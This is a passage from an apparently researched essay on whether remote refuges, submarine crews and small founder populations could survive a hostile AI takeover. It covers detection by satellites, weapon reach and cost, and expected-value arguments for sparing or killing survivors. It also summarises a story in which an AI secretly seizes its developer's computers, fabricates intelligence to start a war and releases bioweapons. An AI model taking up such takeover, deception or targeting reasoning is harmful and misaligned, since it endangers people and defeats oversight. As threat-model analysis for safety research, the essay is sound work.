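At the South Pole the sun sets in March and does not rise until September, so ordinary cameras are of little use for about half the year, though radar can still show the building. The crew already covers the windows in winter because stray light interferes with telescopes and aurora cameras, and they could switch off the remaining outside lamps with almost no effort.

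Radio silence would be harder to bear, because the station's doctor could no longer consult specialists and the crew could not tell a rescue party that anyone was alive. It would save a little power, and shutting down the telescopes and computers would save much more. Halving the electrical load would make the fuel last twice as long and reduce the heat that escapes. Up to this point, the same measures hide the station and save fuel.

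But the crew cannot turn off the heat, because at −60°C they would survive without it for days at most, instead of more than a year. The generator's exhaust is hot, and in extreme cold its water vapour freezes into a trail of ice fog. Someone also has to keep the doors, air intakes and exhausts clear of snow, and radar might detect this clearing over several months.

An observer could still misread the signs. In winter, the air a few metres up is often warmer than the snow surface, so even an unheated building may look slightly warm. Automatic generators could also keep a station warm for a while after everyone inside had died.

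### A village on Tristan da Cunha

Tristan's islanders live in one village on the only large piece of flat land, so it is obvious where to look for them. To be less visible, they could shut down their diesel generators and go without street lights, freezers and some hospital equipment. The island also hosts instruments that monitor for nuclear tests and send their data to Vienna by satellite. If the data stopped, an AI could not tell whether the islanders were dead, hiding or out of diesel.

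The potato fields, a few kilometres from the village, would indicate whether people still lived on the island. They change colour as people dig, plant and harvest, and a season of weeds would suggest that everyone had gone. Cloud often covers the island, but it would not hide the fields for long. If there were a 30 per cent chance of a clear view each day, the chance of at least one in ten days would be 97 per cent ($1 - 0.7^{10}$).

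The main drawback of hiding would therefore be having to abandon the fields. Suppose the islanders let the fields go wild and ate 300 cattle at 400,000 kilocalories each. The meat would feed 230 people for about eight months, whereas the fields could supply potatoes indefinitely. Fishing could make the food last longer, but the islanders would risk being seen in their boats. The watchers might still realize the island was inhabited, since the cattle would be disappearing.

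### People in the forest on North Sentinel

The Sentinelese have no electric lights or radios to reveal them, and they do not farm, so they make few of the clearings that expose villages in the Amazon. GEOSAT's *The Mystery of North Sentinel Island* shows a satellite image in which the rusting hull of the Primrose, a cargo ship, is clearly visible but the islanders are not.

India has struggled to count the Sentinelese. In the 2001 census, officials counted 21 males and 18 females from a distance, according to ESA's *Earth from Space North Sentinel Island*. The 2011 census, also taken from a distance, recorded 15 people, according to Down To Earth's *The Sentinelese and other tribes of the Andamans are minuscule in number*. The government now estimates that there are 50. These figures probably depend more on how many people were on the beach than on births and deaths.

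In 2025 an official told the Press Trust of India that the Indian government was considering a "non-invasive thermal census" but had not settled on a method (The Week, *Census in Andaman Tribal Affairs Ministry may go for 'non-invasive thermal census'*, 2025). Leaves block the infrared light that a thermal camera uses, so the camera would mostly detect people on beaches, in boats and in gaps between trees. It would work better at night, when the ground is cooler than human skin.

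Smoke is the most obvious sign of life on North Sentinel Island. In Tuoi Tre News' *Encroaching world threatens India's last 'uncontacted' tribe* (2026), the anthropologist Anstice Justin recalls seeing it rise from the forest on his first visit in 1986, minutes before the islanders appeared. Nobody could warn the Sentinelese to hide, and hiding would mean giving up fires and therefore cooked food. Early observers reported that neighbouring Andaman peoples kept their fires going because they could not light new ones. If the same is true of the Sentinelese, they might be unable to relight theirs. During the day, they would also have to stay off the reef, where they catch much of their food.

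The island is small enough to search closely. A drone that viewed a strip 50 metres wide at 30 km an hour would cover 1.5 square kilometres an hour, so ten drones could cover all 60 square kilometres in four hours. Trees would hide some people on the first pass, but the drones could make more passes.

### A mine crew underground

At a northern mine, the pit, waste rock, fuel tanks and runway would stay visible for decades after everyone left. But people could hide that they were alive by shutting down the camp and moving into the tunnels.

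They would need surprisingly little air. A hundred people breathe out about 50 cubic metres of carbon dioxide a day. To keep it at 0.5 per cent of the air in the tunnel, they would need

$$\frac{50}{0.005} = 10{,}000\ \text{cubic metres of fresh air a day}$$

That is about 0.12 cubic metres a second, which a small fan could move. In winter, a mine with openings at different heights might not need a fan, because warm air would rise out through the upper one. If the air left at 8°C when it was −25°C outside, it would carry away about 5 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as two electric kettles produce. A camp running on 300 kilowatts would be far more conspicuous. On very cold days, though, moisture in the escaping air would condense into a visible plume and leave frost around the opening.

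Without power for the pumps, the crew would have to live in the upper levels, where the ground is below freezing. People eat more in the cold, and if the crew ate a fifth more, food that would last 150 days in a heated camp would last 125. Blocking every opening to hide the remaining warm air would be much worse, because carbon dioxide could make them ill within weeks.

A crew hiding in a mine also has only a few ways out, and the mine's plans show where the exits are. A watcher that suspected people were inside could put cameras at the exits and wait for someone to come out for food.

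### If the satellites begin to fail

In a limited AI disaster, most of this surveillance might soon end. Satellites need instructions on where to point and ground antennas to receive their images. L3Harris' *WorldView Legion* (2025) describes a system in which customers control the satellites from their own sites with their own encryption keys. If those sites lost their staff and electricity, the satellites could stay in orbit for years without anyone receiving their images.

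An AI that still controlled the network would have to keep the antennas running. Some of the most useful are in the polar regions, because satellites in near-polar orbits pass there on almost every circuit. Svalbard has a large group, and there are others at Norway's Troll station and at McMurdo, where a winter crew could cut their power. The AI would then go longer without new satellite data, but the outage would also reveal that someone was there.

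The satellites wear out. L3Harris gives the newest ones, which reached orbit in 2024 and 2025, a mission life of ten years. Vantor's four older satellites have all worked for more than ten years, but smaller satellites usually have shorter lives. If each lasted five years, maintaining a fleet of 76 would take about 15 launches a year, plus the factories and rockets to support them. A working industry could easily replace them, since ICEYE aimed to build one satellite a week in 2026, but replacement would be impossible if the industry were ruined.

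Survivors would gain less from this decline in satellites than submarine crews would from the loss of undersea sensors, because an AI with no satellites left would still have its old maps and could check whether a known station was occupied with a single aircraft or ship. People who moved after the last satellite image was taken would benefit most, but the cold makes moving nearly impossible in Antarctica.

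### Getting there

An attacker who has found a refuge must still get a weapon to it. Turchin and Green argue that distance could protect an island from land-based robots and short-range drones. Kerguelen has no airport and is too far from anywhere to reach by helicopter, and the return voyage from Réunion takes 28 days.

| Place | Nearest usual base | Distance | Landing place |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Pole station | McMurdo | 1,350 km | Snow runway, normally closed from mid-February to November |
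| Kerguelen | Réunion | Over 3,000 km | No runway |
| Tristan da Cunha | Cape Town | 2,800 km | No runway; small harbour that rough seas often close |
| North Sentinel | Port Blair | About 50 km | Beaches behind coral reefs |
| Diavik mine | Yellowknife | 300 km | Gravel runway, open all year |

The polar night makes flying dangerous but not impossible. In June 2016 a small ski plane flew about 2,400 km from the British station at Rothera to the South Pole, with almost nowhere else to land along the route. It landed in the dark at around −60°C and evacuated two sick workers. Larger ski planes cannot operate safely in that cold because their fuel and hydraulic fluid thicken. Most small drones would fare worse, since their batteries lose much of their capacity at temperatures well above −60°C.

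Armed aircraft have the same difficulties over the ocean. In 1982 the Royal Air Force bombed the runway at Stanley in the Falkland Islands from Ascension Island, more than 6,000 km away. Its first raid needed 11 tanker aircraft to get one bomber to the target and back. An unmanned aircraft on a one-way trip would need much less fuel. An AI could also launch drones from a ship if the ship could operate without a crew or had a crew that would obey the AI.

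People at a remote site could make it harder for aircraft to land. Turchin and Green suggest that New Zealand could block its runways to keep out aircraft carrying infected refugees, and people at a mine could do the same with parked trucks. At the South Pole, the crew could let snow drift over the runway. These measures would not stop a drone that did not need to land, and they would also hinder rescuers.

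Of the places in the table, North Sentinel has the least visible people and is the easiest to reach. According to Tuoi Tre News, the boat trip from Port Blair, now called Sri Vijayapuram, takes two hours. India forbids anyone to come within five kilometres, but people still do. An American landed for five minutes in March 2025, and police arrested two fishermen in the surrounding waters in February 2026. After a catastrophe, there might be no patrols to enforce the ban.

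Long-range missiles avoid nearly all of these obstacles. Some could reach any place in the table in under an hour, in any season, and a building with published coordinates is a fixed target at a known location.

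## Whether an AI would act against people it could find

Turchin and Green think a hostile AI might ignore people in remote places. In their island paper, they write that seeking out such small groups could take too many resources if the groups pose no immediate risk to the AI's interests, though its risk calculation might change over time. They make the same argument about human wars, in which an enemy may lose more by reaching a thinly populated island than by ignoring it.

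For this to work, the survivors must be close to harmless, the AI must lose more than it gains by attacking them, and the place must contain nothing useful to it. Mines may fail the last condition, because they are dug where there is something valuable in the ground, and an AI building power lines and computers would need a great deal of copper. Iceland may fail it too, since its cheap electricity and cold air already attract data centres. Tristan da Cunha has lobsters, which would probably be of no use to an AI.

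### The price of an attack

Weapons that could hit a remote site are cheap for a government. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which can fly about 1,600 km, costs around $2 million according to US Navy budget documents. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone, which may reach 2,000 km, costs $20,000 to $50,000 by outside estimates. The table assumes one weapon per site. The number of mines is also an assumption, and the figure of 30,000 islands is one reading of Turchin and Green's remark that tens of thousands are potentially inhabitable.

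| Sites | Number | Cruise missile at $2 million | Drone at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic stations with winter crews | 40 | $80 million | $2 million |
| Remote mines | 1,000 | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Potentially inhabitable islands | 30,000 | $60 billion | $1.5 billion |

With cruise missiles, the whole list would cost about $62 billion, or 2.3 per cent of the world's military spending in 2024.

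That figure is too low, because neither weapon could reach Tristan or Kerguelen from a mainland, so the AI would also need ships. One warhead would also rarely kill everyone. A missile that destroyed the South Pole's power plant would leave the crew with the separate generator in Pod B, and one that hit Tristan's harbour might leave most of the 230 islanders alive. But even ten missiles for each island would cost $600 billion, less than a quarter of the world's annual military spending.

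An AI that relied on existing arsenals would run out of missiles long before it ran out of money. For most of the past decade the US Navy bought fewer than 200 Tomahawks a year, and it probably has no more than a few thousand. That is enough to strike 40 stations but far too few for 30,000 islands, and any missile fired at an island could not be used against an army. The AI would therefore be most likely to neglect refuges while weapons are scarce and it still has stronger enemies.

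### How harmless is harmless enough

Suppose an AI cares only about protecting what it has. Write $p$ for the chance that a group of survivors eventually costs it everything, $L$ for the value of what it would lose and $c$ for the cost of killing the group. An attack is worthwhile if

$$p\,L > c$$

If $L$ is $100 trillion, a little less than the world's annual output, and $c$ is $2 million, the AI should attack when $p$ is above 1 in 50 million, and few groups of people reliably pose a risk that low.

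A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI would kill even a single survivor, because any risk above zero is worth removing. This leaves out the resources an attack would use. When the risk is small enough, the AI would do better to spend them on something else. The same essay mentions that the AI could use fewer resources by waiting for the survivors' technology to decay. Waiting would work well against the South Pole crew, who would run out of food in about two and a quarter years and could do the AI little harm before then, but not against islanders who grow their own food.

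The AI could also guard people instead of killing them. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that killing everyone would be easier than building a monitoring system that clever people could never get around. His institute has warned for years that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. In a reply to the essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources and face much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

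Soares had all of humanity in mind, but Tristan has one village and one small harbour, and a few cameras could show whether anyone there was building something dangerous. If guarding people ever takes less effort than killing them, that should be true of people who are already isolated.

### Missiles, rival AIs and rebuilding

Of the four settings, a ballistic missile submarine is the least likely to seem harmless to an AI. An Ohio-class boat usually carries about 90 nuclear warheads and can hit targets more than 7,000 km away. Power stations, data centres and chip factories cannot move, and most of their locations are on record. One boat could destroy factories that an AI would struggle to replace, though it could not destroy all the world's computers.

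If an AI thought there was a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, it could justify spending up to $10 billion to prevent the attack. That would buy 1,000 underwater drones at $10 million each. Together they might have about a two in three chance of finding a given boat within 90 days.

The crew may not intend to fire, but an AI would find this hard to verify because a submarine on patrol does not transmit. American crews cannot launch without the combination to a safe, which comes with the launch order. British crews can launch without a code from ashore, and the prime minister's letter may tell them to. A crew that tried to disarm by firing its missiles into empty sea would give away its position, and the first launch would look like an attack.

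Turchin and Green's unarmed yellow submarine would be much less threatening to an AI than an armed one. But its sound signal would reveal its location to the AI, so the crew would be relying on the AI to spare harmless people.

A reader commenting on Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to guard against people launching missiles, committing sabotage or building a competing AI. Soares also gives the last of these as a reason for an AI to kill people, since a humanity that has built one superintelligence might build another.

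This reasoning applies to some refuges much more than others. Training an advanced AI takes a large data centre, a reliable power supply and skilled engineers. A village or a winter crew has none of these. New Zealand and Iceland have electricity, universities and working industry, which helped put them near the top of Boyd and Wilson's rankings but would also give a hostile AI reasons to attack them.

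People could also become more threatening to an AI as they recovered. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that an AI might ignore remote populations, at least as long as they did not start rebuilding civilization. A refuge meant for recovery might therefore protect survivors only until they began to rebuild. Electric light, radio and smelters would also make them easier to detect.

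A small group would take a very long time to become dangerous, though. If Tristan's 230 people increased by 2 per cent a year, they would need about 420 years to reach a million:

$$\frac{\ln(1{,}000{,}000 / 230)}{\ln(1.02)} \approx 423\ \text{years}$$

A million people with early industrial technology would pose little threat to an AI that was still growing after four centuries. Rebuilding is most likely to provoke an attack if the survivors already have factories and engineers and the AI is still weak enough for them to threaten it.

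### Industry that makes the Earth uninhabitable

An AI might also kill people in refuges without paying them any attention. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". According to AISafety.info, data centres and factories might cover the land and scorch it with waste heat, or the AI might take the planet apart for raw materials. Soares says the Earth would freeze if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. Christiano thinks a climate ruined by rapid industrial growth is much more plausible.

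A rough calculation shows how quickly waste heat could become a problem. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If industry releases extra heat $W$, the planet warms until it radiates that heat away as well:

$$T \approx 288 \times \left(1 + \frac{W}{122{,}000}\right)^{1/4}$$

People now use about 20 terawatts. Suppose an AI's industry starts at that level and doubles every year, like the robot economy in *AI 2027*.

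| Years of growth | Heat from industry | Eventual average temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 terawatts | 15°C |
| 8 | 5,120 terawatts | 18°C |
| 10 | 20,480 terawatts | 26°C |
| 12 | 81,920 terawatts | 54°C |

The oceans would delay the warming, and extra water vapour in the air would make it worse. If the warming were the same everywhere, the South Pole would still average about −10°C after the last row, but its crew, like a submarine's, would have run out of food many years earlier.

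The table assumes the energy comes from nuclear power or from sunlight collected in space and sent down to Earth. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. An AI that built most of its industry in space might hardly warm the Earth.

Industry could not begin its years of doubling until the AI could run it without people. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes what this would take if a plague killed everyone. AI systems would have to repair their own equipment and keep the power plants running, and to expand they would also need to mine quartz and turn it into chips.

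The AI would also have to always want more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) responds to people who expect it to be content with a little. He writes that if a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Greenblatt notes that if there were several AIs, a single one that wanted rapid growth could be enough, unless the others stopped it.

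### Whether slight concern would save anyone

Greenblatt argues that an AI would need to care about people only slightly to keep them alive. He estimates that protecting them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He originally thought it about 85 per cent likely that AIs would have at least this much motivation, and about 80 per cent likely that it would then be enough to stop industry from killing most people. Together these give

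$$0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.68$$

which he rounds to 70 per cent.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI may have no reason to give something up even if it would lose very little by doing so. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77, and Arnault would not give a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), maintains that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

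A billionth of an AI's resources could also be a lot. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that about 4 billion galaxies are within reach of colonization, so a billionth of them is four galaxies. One of Greenblatt's readers argued that an AI that cared slightly about people might still spend nothing on them, just as someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to spend a small share of its resources on people however rich it becomes. People often behave this way, and few would kill an alien species to gain a little more territory.

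*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might give AIs a similar attitude. But nobody has observed the motives of a superintelligence, and Greenblatt has since become less optimistic. In a later comment, he gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive.

People in a refuge might also bargain with the AI. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky points out that this does not guarantee the weaker party's survival. When cars replaced horses, it was not always profitable to keep feeding the horses. An AI might likewise get more from an island's land and sunlight than from anything the islanders could sell it. Greenblatt has more hope that someone else, such as an alien civilization that cared about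 humans, would pay the AI to spare them, though no refuge could plan around that.

A missile submarine's crew would be the only people in the four settings with much to bargain with, since they could offer not to fire. But they would have to transmit to negotiate, which would reveal their position. The deal would last only as long as they could still threaten something the AI valued.

### Survival in captivity

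An AI could spare people without leaving them alone. Greenblatt points out that keeping the whole Earth habitable would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter, and that scanning their brains and running them as software might take even less. Tristan's islanders could go on farming their island only if the AI chose to keep the Earth habitable, which would take the most resources.

In Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its developer's computers and spreads copies of itself around the world. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between the major powers, then releases fast-spreading biological weapons. Some are mirror life, organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones, which immune systems might not recognize. U3 rebuilds from hidden industrial bases with the help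 of human collaborators, while what is left of human government falls behind. It eventually confines the few survivors to "managed environments".

Early in this scenario, a missile submarine might be more useful to the AI afloat than sunk, as long as its captain believed the false intelligence. By the end, the AI would have little reason to leave it free. A crew that came ashore into captivity would survive but could not help anyone recover. A future in which people survive only as captives may be a permanent loss, little better than extinction.

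### How many people a takeover might kill

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated in his essay that a takeover would cause extinction about 25 per cent of the time. He thought that about 35 per cent of people would die on average in the other cases, which brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power, so his figures do not cover a limited AI disaster. Of the 25 per cent chance of extinction, about 15 points come from industrial expansion, 5 from the takeover itself and 4 from AIs that actively want to kill people. Hiding would not protect people from industrial expansion, which accounts for more than half of the risk. In the later comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to 35 per cent.

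John Clark Levin (2026) replied that the death toll would probably be either very low or close to total. If the oceans started to boil, he argues, people would fight, and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defences to fail all at once, because hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down only until they are overwhelmed.

Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence leaves nobody alive, or only a tiny fraction of humanity in "zoo-like conditions". He gives 8 per cent to outcomes in which it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to a death toll below 1 per cent. If there is a takeover, he expects it to kill about 89 per cent of people. His figures fit together if a takeover happens in the 37 per cent of cases with more than 1 per cent dead, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

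$$\frac{0.29 + 0.08 \times 0.5}{0.37} \approx 0.89$$

Both sets of numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his essay "low-effort notes". Levin's point about resistance matters for refuges because an AI at war with people elsewhere might not distinguish between a quiet island and one helping the resistance. He also doubts that a hostile AI would judge sensibly whether an attack was worthwhile, since today's systems often misbehave irrationally. Such an AI might attack the South Pole even if it had nothing to gain.

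### What each adversary would do

In a limited AI disaster, nothing would decide whether to spare survivors. A pathogen infects anyone it reaches, and runaway weapons attack whatever their software identifies as a target. A village or polar station might not match any target, but a missile submarine could, because navies build weapons to hunt submarines. If those weapons ran out of control, the submarine could be in more danger than the station.

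An AI that controlled satellites but still needed existing industry would have the strongest reasons to ignore small groups. AI Impacts, a research group, thinks an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, but people in remote places do not run its power stations. They would be safer mainly because the AI had few weapons to spare. Greenblatt and Christiano both think a weaker AI is more likely to kill large numbers of people during a takeover, because it cannot be sure of winning otherwise. Such an AI would probably attack missile submarines first, then places that could support an army or a rival AI. It might want a mine for its metal, but it could leave Tristan da Cunha and the South Pole until much later.

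Once an AI had its own growing industry, it could attack every island using very little of its resources. The survivors would also threaten it less, because 90 warheads could not destroy factories spread across the planet and beyond. People's survival would then depend mostly on what its industry did to the Earth and whether it cared enough to protect them. Competition between AIs would make survival less likely, because a month's delay that is trivial for an AI without rivals could decide a war between two of them. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

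## Whether the survivors could rebuild a society

A group that survives a catastrophe can still die out later if it has too few children or if too many of them are unhealthy. It can also last for centuries without recovering the knowledge its ancestors had.

### Inbreeding and chance loss

Everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do little damage as long as the other parent supplies a working copy of the gene. Relatives often carry the same variants, so their children are more likely to inherit two faulty copies. In a small closed group, everyone is soon related. The group also loses variants by chance, for example when the only carrier has no children, and some of the lost variants might have protected people against a future disease.

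How fast this happens depends on the effective population size, $N_e$. This is the size of an ideal population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, give the standard equation:

$$\frac{H_t}{H_0} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t = 1 - F$$

Here $H_0$ is the diversity at the start, $H_t$ is what remains after $t$ generations, and $F$ measures inbreeding. A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1 per cent of its diversity each generation.

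Since 1980 many conservationists have followed the 50/500 rule. An effective population size of 50 is supposed to prevent serious harm from inbreeding for about five generations, and 500 to preserve a species' ability to adapt indefinitely. Frankham and colleagues want to double both numbers. The original 50 came from animal breeders' opinions and limited data on domestic and laboratory animals. Frankham and colleagues calculate that five generations at that size would cut the fitness of wild animals (their success in surviving and reproducing) by about 26 per cent. Keeping the loss to 10 per cent would require an effective size of 142. They settled on at least 100 because the data are limited and natural selection may remove some harmful variants.

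Not everyone accepts the change. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, notes that Jamieson and Allendorf still consider 50 and 500 sufficient. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) called their own figures conservative in a reply to those two and to Franklin, who first proposed the rule. A population that falls short of the long-term number can still survive. Hardly any livestock breeds have an effective size of 1,000, according to *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*.

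After five generations in a population of 50, the average child would be slightly less inbred than a child of first cousins. Turchin and Green cite research in which birth defects were 1.3 to 1.6 times as common among the children of first cousins, which would raise the usual rate of 3 per cent to about 4 to 5 per cent. A colony could bear that rate, but birth defects are only part of the harm from inbreeding, and without hospitals the effects on people may be closer to those in Frankham's wild animals than to those in modern families.

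### Too few women

An uneven sex ratio reduces the effective size. If $N_m$ men and $N_f$ women have children,

$$N_e = \frac{4N_m N_f}{N_m + N_f}$$

A submarine crew of 145 men and 10 women has an effective population size of about 37, compared with 155 if the same number of people were evenly split between men and women. With ten women, the figure cannot exceed 40 however many men there are. Frozen sperm would therefore add almost nothing, though Hanson suggests storing it, as do Turchin and Green. Frozen embryos would help more because they carry other women's genes, but the same ten women would have to bear the children, and someone aboard would have to know how to implant the embryos.

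Even 37 is optimistic, because it depends on any of the 145 men being a potential father. If the women formed ten lasting couples, the effective population size would be 20.

The US Navy opened its submarines to women in 2010. Several hundred women were serving on them by the mid-2020s, but many crews still had only a few or none. Women have served on Britain's missile submarines since 2014 and remain a small minority. Russian crews are all male, as far as outsiders know. Women make up roughly a third of the workforce at American Antarctic stations, often less in winter, and about a sixth of the workforce in Canadian mining. The table uses 20 women for a mixed submarine crew, 25 per cent for the winter crews and 16 per cent for the mine.

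| Group | Men | Women | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine with ten women | 145 | 10 | 37 |
| Submarine with 20 women | 135 | 20 | 70 |
| South Pole winter crew | 34 | 11 | 33 |
| McMurdo winter crew | 141 | 47 | 141 |
| 100 people left at a mine | 84 | 16 | 54 |

These are upper limits because they assume everyone is young enough to have children. That is nearly true on a submarine, where most of the crew are in their twenties and thirties, but less so at a station or mine. Differences in family size also lower the effective size. In wild animals, Frankham and colleagues put the effective size at about a tenth to a fifth of the headcount. At that ratio, a colony would need 500 to 1,000 members to reach their short-term threshold of 100, although the ratio for people may well be higher.

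Growing quickly would limit the loss of genetic diversity. A colony that stayed at an effective size of 37 for ten generations would lose about 13 per cent of its diversity. If it doubled in every generation, it would never lose more than 3 per cent. But growth also depends on the number of women. Before modern medicine, roughly one birth in a hundred killed the mother. At that rate, if ten women each planned to have eight children, there would be about a 55 per cent chance that at least one of them would die in childbirth. Some women might not want children at all, and a colony that forced them would be committing a crime and risking violence.

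Small islands have a better balance of sexes but often too few young people. In 2014 Pitcairn had 31 working-age people who were fit to work, only seven of them under 40. Tristan da Cunha's school has fewer than 30 pupils. Yet both islands show how few founders a settlement can have. Tristan's people descend mainly from eight men and seven women, a founding population with an effective size of about 15. The community has lasted two centuries with occasional help from ships and doctors, but it has an unusually high rate of asthma, which geneticists trace to a few of the founders.

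Nine mutineers from HMS Bounty settled on Pitcairn Island in 1790 with six Polynesian men and about a dozen women. Disputes over the women helped start a series of killings, and by 1800 only one of the 15 men was alive. That is an alarming precedent for a crew of 145 men and ten women. Even in the much safer conditions of the US National Science Foundation's Antarctic programme, 59 per cent of women said they had experienced sexual harassment or assault there, according to a 2022 report for the foundation.

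### Were there only 70 founders?

Turchin and Green think one submarine crew could be enough, partly on the grounds that groups of around 70 people colonized Polynesia and the Americas. Hanson uses the same figure to justify his minimum of 100. Both rely on two genetic studies, neither of which counted 70 people.

For the Americas, Hey (2005), in *On the Number of New World Founders*, estimated an effective size of fewer than 80. The headcount was probably several times larger, because it included children, old people and adults who left no descendants. Later estimates of the effective size vary widely. *A Three-Stage Colonization Model for the Peopling of the Americas* reanalysed Hey's data with additional DNA and estimated 1,000 to 5,400. Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, compared DNA from Native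 Americans, Siberians and Chinese people and estimated about 250, but could not rule out nearly 4,000. They sampled only ten Native Americans, each from a different people. Another estimate they review is as low as 87, so Hey may still have been right about the effective size.

If the ratio of effective to actual population size were the same for humans as for wild animals, an effective size of 250 would mean 1,250 to 2,500 people. This fits *Novel alleles gained during the Beringian isolation period*, which describes a few thousand people entering Beringia, the land that then joined Siberia to Alaska, about 30,000 years ago. Their descendants lived there for thousands of years before spreading south.

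The Polynesian figure counts only women. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *Mitochondria and maori migrations* describes the research, which used mitochondrial DNA, inherited only from mothers, and concluded that at least 50 to 100 women founded the Māori population of New Zealand. An equal number of men would bring the total to at least 100 to 200 adults. The estimate applies only to New Zealand.

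Those settlers may also have planned the move. *Genetic characterization of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago* describes a mass migration in the early 14th century, citing the diversity of the first generation's DNA and how fast people spread along the coast. A computer simulation in *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* also produced several settlements at nearly the same time, but the paper notes that favourable winds could explain this without a plan. Either way, the settlers were families of farmers and sailors with crops and canoes, so a submarine crew might be as numerous but would have little else in common with them.

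### A million people in 300 years

Turchin and Green estimate that a crew's descendants could number a million in nearly 300 years "in the best case". Starting from 155, this needs a yearly growth rate of

$$\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{155}\right)^{1/300} - 1 \approx 3.0\%$$

The population would have to double about every 24 years. With 27 years between generations, each woman would need an average of 4.4 children who survived to adulthood. If a third of children died young, she would have to give birth between six and seven times, and if half died, about nine times.

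Some communities have grown even faster. The Hutterites, a religious farming community in North America, grew by about 4.1 per cent a year between 1880 and 1950. Pitcairn's population grew by about 3.6 per cent a year, from about 35 when a ship found the settlement in 1808 to 194 in 1856. Over a longer period, if 400 people settled New Zealand's large, fertile, empty islands around 1300 and had 100,000 descendants when James Cook landed in 1769, their population grew by about 1.2 per cent a year.

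| Growth per year | Example | Time from 155 people to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | Hutterites, 1880–1950 | 220 years |
| 3.6% | Pitcairn, 1808–1856 | 250 years |
| 3.0% | Turchin and Green's best case | 300 years |
| 1.2% | Māori, about 1300–1769 | 740 years |
| 0.07% | Hanson's figure for early farmers worldwide | 12,700 years |

Population growth of 3 per cent a year is possible for a few decades, but none of these communities sustained it for three centuries. The Hutterites had doctors and a market for their crops, and Pitcairn's people ran short of land. Early farming populations grew so slowly partly because other people already occupied much of the good land. The first few thousand survivors in an empty world would not face that limit.

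Disasters would slow the colony's growth. UC Santa Barbara's *The Population Paradox* describes work by Michael Gurven and Raziel Davison on ten groups of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers. Many such groups grow quickly today, although humanity barely grew for most of its history. Gurven and Davison think slightly lower birth rates or higher death rates in the past, combined with occasional catastrophes, could explain the difference. If a famine or epidemic killed half of the submarine crew's descendants once a century, they would need about 390 years instead of 300 to reach the same population, assuming no such disaster struck while the colony was still tiny.

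The calculation also treats all 155 people as potential parents. With only ten women, the colony would effectively start from about 20 people and need roughly 370 years at 3 per cent growth.

### Skills and lost technology

Hanson argues that 100 people could not support an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and books about industry would be of little use without factories. They might have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, then farm until there were enough for industry. He expects that once their population could grow and they could share inventions as fast as early farmers did, humanity would return to its present size and productivity within 20,000 years. He therefore suggests filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could take turns inside to keep their skills.

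Beckstead replies that if many people survived elsewhere, they would include plenty of farmers, hunters and people who already live off the grid, so the refuge would hold only a small share of those skills. Most houses, mines and roads would also remain. He does take seriously a worry raised by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, that modern technology may have depended on an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe and might never have arisen elsewhere. If so, isolated hunter-gatherers could survive indefinitely without industrializing, and people who knew how science works would be worth saving even if they were bad at farming.

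A small group can also lose skills. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at least 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's few thousand people had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones there, but the Tasmanians had stopped making bone tools and eating most fish thousands of years before that.

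In Henrich's model, young people copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to produce one of those few. A group keeps a skill if its size is at least

$$n^* = e^{\,\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

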